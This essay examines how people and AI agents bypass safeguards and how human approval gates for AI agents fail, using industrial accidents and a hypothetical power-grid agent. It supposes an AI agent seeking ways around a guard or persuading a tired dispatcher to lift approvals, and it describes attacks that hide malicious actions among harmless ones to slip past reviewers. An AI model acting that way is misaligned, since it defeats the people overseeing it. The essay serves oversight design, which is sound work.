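| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies where defeating had caused an accident | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Managers who tolerate the defeating of safeguards may encourage it, but badly designed machines could also lead workers to defeat safeguards and managers to tolerate it. Where managers didn't tolerate it, respondents still thought safeguards were defeated on more than a fifth of machines, so strict management is evidently not enough to prevent it.

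Suppliers can also set a bad example. About one respondent in five had known a manufacturer's staff to defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine. Some said the fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine came with the spare tongue.

The storm puts the network company in the same position as people who are troubleshooting. Something has already gone wrong, they need to see and move things quickly, and the safeguard hinders them.

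### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a power surge destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine during a test of its backup electricity supply. The operators had disabled several safety systems beforehand. This wasn't difficult, because they could bypass some automatic shutdowns by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and the operating procedures sometimes allowed it. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking the rules. They also said that the operators felt extreme pressure to finish the test that night because the next chance was a year away.

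The nuclear safety advisers of the IAEA, the UN's atomic energy agency, at first found this account plausible but later revised it. They learned that blocking the emergency cooling system was an approved step in the test and that the chief engineer had authorised it, and they concluded that the blocking didn't affect the accident. The operators had also blocked an automatic shutdown triggered by the turbines stopping, but normal procedures required this at low power.

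That shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. As the shutdown rods entered the core from the top, they pushed water out of the bottom, which could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction there. Engineers had discovered this design flaw at another plant in 1983, and the chief designer had promised changes but made none.

Chernobyl is therefore poor evidence that disabling safeguards causes disasters, though it is often cited for this. It is better evidence of how casually people can treat safeguards. The emergency cooling stayed blocked for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, which the test didn't require. Requiring a second person's approval made no difference, because the chief engineer also wanted the test to go ahead.

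### Deepwater Horizon

Explosions on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the crew had set some gas detectors to an "inhibited" mode, which showed detections on the control panel but didn't sound an alarm. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that this was standard practice, so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* gives steam from a shower and smoke in the welding shop as examples of what could cause a false alarm.

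The general alarm, which warns everyone on board, didn't sound when it should have. The technician, Michael Williams, who was suing the rig's owner, Transocean, blamed the inhibited mode. Transocean replied that this was "not a safety oversight". Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill* quotes the company as saying that a person on the bridge controlled the alarm, and that too many false alarms can themselves be a safety risk. The Coast Guard also found that someone had to sound the alarm by hand. Procedures required the crew to do this after two gas detectors went off, and their failure to do it probably mattered more than the inhibited mode.

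The crew's bypass of a safety cut-off in the drillers' cabin is harder to defend. The cabin contained a control panel for the blowout preventer, the seabed equipment meant to seal the well in an emergency. Air pressure inside the panel kept gas away from its electrical parts, and the power cut off automatically if the pressure dropped. Opening the panel's doors triggered the cut-off, so the crew bypassed it. A crew member said it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. The US Coast Guard couldn't establish exactly what ignited the gas, so nobody knows whether this bypass contributed to the explosions.

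The rig also had an emergency engine shutdown, which nobody used. The officer on watch could see several gas alarms but had no training or procedure for shutting down the engines in response. Doing so might have prevented or delayed an explosion, but the engines kept the rig in position above the well, and drifting might have damaged the pipe connecting the rig to the well.

After the explosions, the captain asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well. The captain was supposed to take command in an emergency but didn't know that this included the authority to disconnect. Asking permission may have made no difference, because another crew member had already pressed the button and the signal never left the panel, but it could have led to deaths if the equipment had been working.

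### Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train overturned near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six passengers. It had taken a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h. NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident* records the official finding that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest.

The train at Waterfall had a deadman pedal, which is meant to apply the brakes if the driver stops holding it in position. But the weight of the driver's legs kept it in place. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, a driving instructor had warned the railway about this in 1988. The manufacturer replied in 1991 that it could only happen with a driver heavier than 115 kg, and the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg.

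As far as anyone knows, nobody had bypassed the pedal that morning, but investigators learned that some drivers wedged it with the stick of a signalling flag. They examined 29 other cars at random and found marks consistent with wedging in every one, although maintenance workers may have made some of them. Drivers had complained that using the deadman system caused injuries similar to repetitive strain, which may be one reason some wedged the pedal.

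The train's guard, the other safeguard, could have applied the emergency brake but didn't. Guards weren't trained to recognise a speeding train, some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, and drivers generally expected a guard to call them before braking.

These trains lacked a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver does something at regular intervals. A study for the inquiry concluded that one would have prevented the accident. A pedal only detects whether something heavy is resting on it, while a vigilance device requires the driver to keep acting, which an unconscious person can't do. The device can't fully replace the pedal, because a train can reach a dangerous speed between checks.

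### Giving people less reason to bypass

KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from the German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, advises manufacturers to reduce the incentive to defeat a safeguard, make defeating it harder, and design the machine to detect when this happens. KAN considers reducing the incentive by far the most important. To make defeat harder, a switch can be designed to recognise a coded tongue, so that operators can't bypass it with a spare one. To detect defeat, a controller can check whether its signals are plausible, and might flag a door that apparently stayed shut through a whole day of repairs.

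ISO 14119, the international standard for switches on machine guards, puts the measures in a similar order. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a company that makes such switches, describes how designers first apply basic measures, then consider whether anyone would still have a foreseeable motive to defeat the switch. If so, they try to remove the motive, for example with special modes for setting up, fault finding or maintenance. They need additional obstacles only if the motive remains. The standard is now in its third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). The trade magazine SHP noted that an earlier edition applied to builders of new equipment and didn't directly affect machines already in use, so workers may have to keep using badly designed old machines for decades.

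A repair mode might let a fitter open the door while the machine moves slowly, but only while the fitter holds down a button. The breaker could have a similar mode for testing. After replacing a part, technicians may want the agent to open and close the breaker twenty times. If a dispatcher has to sign all twenty opening commands, somebody will be tempted to leave the signing card in the reader. The controller could instead allow unsigned commands whenever the isolating switches on both sides of the breaker are open. No current can then flow through the breaker, so operating it can't cut off the hospital. When someone closes either isolating switch, the signature requirement returns automatically.

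A safe mode also has to be convenient. KAN found that people defeat safeguards even on machines that have safe modes, usually because the modes slow down the work or restrict the view. If the breaker's test mode takes ten minutes to start, technicians will probably leave the card in the reader, which takes no time.

### Making a bypass temporary and visible

People sometimes have good reasons to bypass a safeguard, such as testing a sensor without shutting down a chemical plant. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in such plants, allows bypasses under certain conditions. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, recognises the standard as good practice in its *Discipline guidance*. As quoted in Schneider Electric's *Triconex Safety View*, the standard requires operators to be told how long a bypass may last and what to do before and during it. The plant may keep running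 only if an analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough during the bypass. The training site Instrumentation Tools also recommends approval before each bypass, a display of all active bypasses, and audits of how people use them.

A good compensating measure for the hospital's breaker would be to have the hospital start its generators before anyone suspends the approval requirement. If the agent then opened the breaker by mistake, the hospital would already have power, and if a generator failed to start, the company would know not to suspend the requirement.

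A time limit in a manual doesn't end a bypass. The five-year bypass on Deepwater Horizon could have lasted just as long with "maximum eight hours" written beside the panel. A self-restoring bypass has a timer that turns the safeguard back on unless someone deliberately extends the bypass. At a substation, the timer should be in the controller, because a timer in the control room's software might not be able to restore the safeguard if a storm cuts the connection between the control room and the substation.

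Operators may not notice a bypass even when a panel displays it. Seven months before the Deepwater Horizon explosions, an audit for BP found a panel in the drillers' cabin showing several faults and an override that made the fire and gas detection system inoperable. The driller and assistant driller on duty were unaware of them. Too many alarms remain a problem in drilling cabins. In *Transocean drilling cabin alarm management systems*, Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, reports high alarm rates and many standing alarms.

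Another warning light on the dispatcher's screen would therefore achieve little. It would be better to alert someone who isn't busy with the storm and has a reason to care. For example, the controller could message the hospital's duty engineer when the approval requirement is turned off, and again every half hour until it is back on.

### A second person and a delay

After Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities began requiring two keys to bypass a reactor's emergency protection. This prevents one person from acting alone, but two people can still make the same mistake. The chief engineer's approval at Chernobyl and the German managers' tolerance suggest that the second keyholder shouldn't be the first one's boss. As with a split signing key, it also helps if the keyholders want different things.

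The company could also make people wait for a bypass, just as it could delay software updates. If suspending the approval requirement takes 48 hours, a manager who requests it at the height of the storm will usually be too late. But weather forecasts often give several days' warning, so a cautious manager could request the bypass whenever rain was likely and have it ready when the storm arrived.

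The company could limit this by making each request expire if nobody uses it within 12 hours of its becoming available. To keep a bypass always ready, the manager would then have to make a new request every 12 hours, or 14 a week, which any reviewer would notice. But a delay also holds up people with good reasons, so it suits planned work better than emergencies.

### Making it easy to return to human control

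Delays and second signatures should apply only to weakening a safeguard. Any dispatcher should be able to tighten control alone and immediately, as with the list of routine commands. The captain of Deepwater Horizon asked permission to use an emergency control, and the guard at Waterfall worked in a culture where braking without asking first could seem presumptuous. If people need someone else's agreement to restore human control, they are likely to delay while they wonder whether they are overreacting.

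Ideally, human control should also return if nobody does anything. A good deadman device works this way, stopping the train unless the driver makes a continual effort to keep it moving. A bypass at the substation could likewise expire unless a dispatcher renews it every half hour. As Waterfall showed, the renewal must require an action that nobody can replace with a weight or a wedge. In software, a script that renews the bypass automatically would have the same effect as a wedge, and a coding agent could write one in seconds.

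Returning to human control isn't always safe, however. If the requirement for human approval is restored while sixty faults are waiting, a single dispatcher may have more decisions than anyone could make. The agent should finish any step that would be dangerous to interrupt, then present the remaining commands in order of urgency. If restoring the requirement overwhelms the dispatcher with requests, nobody will want to do it again.

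### When the safeguard blocks the rescue

Suppose the dispatcher collapses at the desk, as the driver did at Waterfall, while a live wire lies on the road. The agent correctly proposes opening the breaker, but the dispatcher can't approve it. The wire will stay live longer if the company has made the approval requirement harder to remove.

Machine builders have the same problem with guards that lock until the moving parts stop, which protect people outside but could trap someone inside. ISO's draft revision of the standard (2021) has a section on supplementary releases for these locks. A release on the inside lets a trapped worker get out, and one on the outside lets a rescuer get in.

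The network company could provide emergency access, which lifts a safeguard quickly but leaves evidence and doesn't last. It might work like this:

1. The shift manager breaks a seal to take out an emergency card, then enters the breaker's number and a reason.
2. The substation controller accepts the card immediately. It notifies the hospital and the regulator, but neither has to agree.
3. The access covers only that breaker and ends after 30 minutes by the controller's own clock. Extending it requires another request and another reason.
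4. Within a few days, someone from outside the control room examines what happened and replaces the seal.

The card should preserve human approval if it can. If the dispatcher has collapsed, it should let the manager sign the command in the dispatcher's place rather than let the agent act without a signature. A card that lets the agent act alone makes sense only when there are more urgent commands than the available people could review.

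This arrangement gives up some protection. If the company lets the agent act alone for 30 minutes in each of six storms a year, the breaker lacks an approval requirement for three of the year's 8,760 hours. Those are probably the three most dangerous hours, so the risk is out of proportion to their length. A thief with the card could also get past the whole system in a minute. Apple removed emergency access from its servers altogether, but a power company would find it harder to do without.

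The review can't undo a death, and its value depends on who does it. A director who wanted the power back quickly is unlikely to criticise a manager for using the card. But punishing every use would be a mistake, because the next manager might hesitate when the card was needed. Repetition is the most useful thing to look for. If managers use the card twenty times in a year for the same reason, the approval gate probably needs redesigning. Extensions deserve the same attention, since covering an eight-hour night would take 16 half-hour periods.

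Some companies may decide that abuse is a greater risk than a blocked rescue, and rely on people to open the breaker by hand. An approval requirement that nobody can lift seems indefensible if the equipment sometimes has to move to save a life and there is no manual alternative.

### How far machine guards resemble approval gates

Machine guards and approval gates both slow down work every day to prevent rare accidents. The people they annoy can usually disable them, and those people's managers benefit from the faster work. The heavy use of bypass modes in coding agents suggests that people treat the two similarly. Control rooms are unlikely to be a complete exception.

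But the German percentages don't transfer to AI agents, because they are estimates about factories, where the person who defeats a guard is often the one who could lose a hand. The shift manager who suspends the approval requirement is in no such danger, since most of the risk falls on patients and people on the road. That might make bypassing more common, but a dispatcher knows that a mistake could black out a hospital and may be more careful than someone clearing a jammed machine for the tenth time that day.

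A worker has to defeat physical guards one machine at a time, whereas a single software setting could remove the approval requirement from all thirty of the company's critical breakers. But software also makes some remedies easier, because a controller can time a bypass and report it, while a spare tongue used to defeat a door switch may stay there for years.

Unlike a lathe, an AI agent might look for ways around a guard that prevents it from completing its task. It might also persuade a tired dispatcher that the approval requirement is causing the delay. Any system for suspending approvals therefore has to keep the agent from making, renewing or approving a suspension request. The standards for machine guards offer little help with this because they were written with human tampering in mind.

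The biggest difference between a machine guard and an approval gate is that a closed guard protects a worker who isn't paying attention, while an approval gate depends on the approver's attention. An inspector can find the spare tongue someone has put in a door switch to bypass a guard. But if a dispatcher signs every command within a second of its appearing, the inspector will find a working gate and a valid signature for every command.

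## Whether a mandatory approval is still a decision

A dispatcher who signs every command within a second may have followed the fault from the start and know the agent is right, or may have stopped reading the commands. The logs would look identical in either case. The most direct way to find out is to show the dispatcher a command they ought to refuse.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

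Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the study changed only the text on the screen. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

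Anthropic compared their answers with those of auto mode's classifier, the second model that reviews the agent's actions:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

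Tiredness or habit could explain the decline, but not the low starting point. Even early on, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might have kept them rejecting 17% of these commands, which is still a very poor rate for a safeguard.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may not have known what a normal command looked like in those projects. A dispatcher who has worked on the same network for ten years might do much better. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

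Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to justify a change that lets the agent work longer without a person. It didn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Blocking too much is unlikely to explain the classifier's score, though, because an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's March test. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they probably don't account for a gap of 75 points.

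### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence that they approve without reviewing, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. Users are evidently willing to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

In the flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). This is also evidence against the approval prompts, but it is weak because users chose their own modes. "Serious" meant roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

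A user may be asked to approve a plan before the work starts, or a single command in the middle of it. Most people are better placed to judge whether a plan in ordinary language is what they wanted than whether a command is safe. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervened, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, while 34% said that it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

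Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the prompt "Open breaker 14?" is uninformative to a dispatcher who doesn't remember that breaker 14 feeds the hospital.

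However, the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous steps, because many of those users probably just wanted a different approach. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since the agent can write another. Anthropic's experiment planted its dangerous commands in prompts rather than plans, so it didn't test whether people would notice a dangerous step in an otherwise sensible plan.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to make people careful with approval prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Developers working on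 safety-critical systems did so more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

These are self-reports, and people who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. But the link between awareness and approval remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey therefore gives us less reason to hope that dispatchers will read every prompt because a hospital is at stake.

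### What a gate can handle and what it is worth

At 30 seconds a review, a dispatcher who does nothing else can judge at most 120 commands an hour. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, expresses this kind of limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items to review, L is the time that each review needs, and C is the reviewing time available. If sixty faults each need three switching commands, V is 180 and the reviews take an hour and a half. A dispatcher who has to finish in an hour gets 20 seconds for each, minus the time spent on the phone. Hiring a second dispatcher doubles C, but that takes months, and a new version of the agent could double V overnight.

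The value of the gate depends on how many bad actions it catches. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are bad and each bad one costs 1,000 units. Without a gate, the average loss is 10 units per action. Using the rates from Anthropic's experiment, a gate would save:

| Reviewer | Share of bad actions caught | Saved per action |
|---|---|---|
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.5 units |
| Person, average | 13.6% | 1.4 units |
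| Person, early in the session | 17% | 1.7 units |
| Classifier | 89% | 8.9 units |

These figures leave out losses from delay and from good actions that the reviewer blocks. If the company loses 2 units for each 30-second wait, the average human gate loses about 0.6 units per action. The company would then be better off with no gate than with the human one, though the classifier would still be well worth having.

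The result changes if a bad action causes a higher loss, such as 100,000 units. The same inattentive person then saves 136 units per action, which justifies a long wait. A poor reviewer can therefore be worth keeping on the hospital's breaker if the company has nothing better, but the company shouldn't treat the reviewer's signature as evidence that opening the breaker is safe.

A company can also mistake a decline in its reviewer's catch rate for an improvement in the agent. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 proposed actions are bad. A reviewer who catches 17% of bad actions finds 1.7 on average and misses 8.3. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the reviewer finds 0.5 and misses 9.5. Unless the missed errors come to light some other way, the company's records will show fewer bad proposals, even though the agent is making just as many.

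### Oversight as a legal fiction

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, which is to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it. This leads to a second problem. A promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts it, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

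Green doubts that training people or providing explanations of algorithms' outputs is enough to fix this, and proposes relying on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it planned to rely on works. It could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review the proposal. By that standard, the network company couldn't count the dispatcher's approval as a safeguard until it had tested its dispatchers.

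It is sensible to demand evidence that human review works, but that doesn't determine what to do when the evidence shows it works poorly. Anthropic tested human review, found that it performed poorly and changed the reviewer. Green's argument suggests also asking whether the agent should have been able to run such dangerous commands at all.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, discussed earlier with the *McCain* collision, explains who suffers when oversight is a formality. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the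 core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. The press blamed human error in its headlines, and a presidential commission wrote early in its report that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. But the same report also described poor control room design and systemic problems at the plant, where managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

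Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless said that Uber was probably not at fault, and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may well have been looking at a phone, but people are known to be bad at watching a machine for hours in case it makes a mistake.

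Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries.

The breaker's records could easily make matters worse for the dispatcher. A signed log can be used to identify within minutes who approved the command, but finding out why the agent proposed it may take months. To be fair to the dispatcher, the log should also record what the screen displayed, how long they had to read it and how many other commands were waiting.

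### How readily people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

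Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. A real product would presumably be wrong less often than the 12 times in 40 in the study, but its users could then be even less prepared for a mistake.

Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's answers. Physicians whose answers from ChatGPT contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

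In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if that took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. So if a dispatcher can approve with one button but has to write an explanation to refuse, the screen's design encourages approval.

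Some studies find a much smaller effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point with the general public on an identification task and found automation bias rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples. Participants made their own identification before receiving the AI's advice, which may have helped them resist it. But the study counted only people who switched to a wrong answer, so it can't show how often people overlook something the AI missed.

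Most of these experiments are short, but Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes from AI agents over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Meanwhile, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

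Approvals may have risen out of habit, or because the agents improved, since all four of the main ones received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues favour habit because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But reviewers also comment less when the code has fewer faults. Without a measure of code quality, the data can't show whether reviewers grew complacent or were right to trust the agents more.

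### Asking less often

One remedy is to save people's attention for the actions that need it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose reliability is 100% for the first 25 reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. An automatic guard decides which of 125 actions to send to this reviewer. When the guard sends all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. When it sends 64% of them, 42% of the dangerous actions get through, because the reviewer is less tired when the dangerous ones arrive.

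An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success against a guard that referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. Against a guard that referred only 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's experiment found a change in the same direction, but from a different starting point, because its real testers were far from perfect at the beginning.

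An experiment with real people gives less support to asking rarely. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

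| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user sets a rule for each kind of action beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about.

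Even so, Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers. The tasks and the people were different, but Yan's prompts were also in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. It's easier to stay alert when bad actions come every few minutes than when there is only one.

### Giving people something to judge

If people are better at judging plans than commands, the dispatcher could approve a whole switching plan at once: move the hospital's load to the neighbouring line, open the breaker, then earth the dead line. The gate would then have to refuse any command that wasn't in the plan or came out of order. But conditions may change between the first step and the last, which is why Flores Montano's design requires separate approval for each consequential action. A reasonable compromise is to approve the routine steps together and require separate approval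 before the breaker opens.

At that point, the dispatcher needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such evidence in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice was seriously wrong in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of the advice. They scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

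The trial tested both cues together, so either could be responsible. The traffic light would also fail if all the models made the same mistake. The network company has better evidence than a second opinion from similar software. The screen could display the relay's reading of the current, the police report about the wire, and the result of the hospital's last generator test.

The approval screen should also state what the command will do and whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. None of this helps a dispatcher who has no time to read, so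 more detailed screens make sense only if there are fewer of them.

### Testing the reviewers

The company can find out whether its dispatchers are paying attention by repeating Anthropic's experiment on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known bad outputs among those awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests limiting how much each person reviews and leaving some decisions entirely to humans, so that they keep their skills.

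For the breaker, the substation controller would have to recognise a planted command and refuse it even if it had a valid signature. Early results would be imprecise. If dispatchers caught three of 20 planted commands, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. That would be enough to show that the approval step hardly works, but not to compare two dispatchers.

Planted cases may also improve dispatchers' attention by making bad commands less rare. But nobody would want to plant one during a storm, so the company would be measuring them on quiet days. Full simulator exercises could fill part of that gap.

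Yu and colleagues suggest simpler measures, such as rotating reviewers and reviewing long runs of approvals. A long run can be innocent, so it justifies checking someone's work but not punishing them. Dispatchers who expected punishment could break up their runs by refusing a harmless command now and then.

### Combining a classifier with a person

A classifier can reduce how much a person has to review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. A classifier that catches 89% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others would refer about 129 actions to a person. Reviewing those at 30 seconds each would take just over an hour, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000.

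But the reviewer can also approve actions that the classifier blocked. Yan's participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions that the model referred to them. If the reviewer here approved blocked actions at the same rate, the combination would stop only 48 of the 100 bad actions, while the classifier alone would have stopped 89. Overruling a block should therefore be harder than approving an ordinary request, perhaps by requiring a second person. The 11 bad actions that the classifier missed would never reach a human.

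For the most serious actions, the company could require both the dispatcher and the classifier to approve. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring both approvals would have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier caught alone, because people were not especially good at spotting the ones it missed. A dispatcher with separate information ought to catch more of those, but the company would have to test this.

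Classifiers also have blind spots. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for them by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen auto mode's classifier, whose miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. No one could retrain a thousand human reviewers that quickly. But every customer shares whatever weaknesses remain, so an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them.

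### Whether a classifier is human authority

An approval gate makes an action wait until a person authorises it. A classifier that lets the action through without a person's authorisation isn't an approval gate, however many dangerous commands it stops. It is more like the protective relays on the power network, which are automatic safeguards that people chose, set and can replace.

A classifier that enforces a user's instruction not to publish any code is carrying out a decision that a human made, while a person who clicks "approve" without reading arguably isn't exercising authority at all. This is a fair argument for the classifier in cases the user has thought about. It's much weaker where the classifier has to guess what the user would have wanted, and most of its misses in the March test came from mistaking something the user had said for permission.

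Rarely using a power is also different from not having it. A dispatcher who has signed two hundred commands without much thought can still refuse the next one if a hospital calls to say that its generator has failed. If a classifier is the only check on the agent's commands to the breaker, the dispatcher can't refuse a command and has to stop the agent before it acts. But the off-switch game implies that waiting for a person is worthwhile only if their choices depend on whether the action is good, so the company can't assume that the power to refuse justifies the wait.

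For routine switching, a well-tested classifier is probably the better safeguard, provided the company admits that nobody is approving those commands. The hospital's breaker should have both a classifier to screen the proposal and a dispatcher to make the decision. Dispatchers have time to consider such commands carefully. If the agent opens each of the company's thirty critical breakers twice a year, spending five minutes on each opening would take five hours a year, although a bad storm could require a dozen openings in one night.
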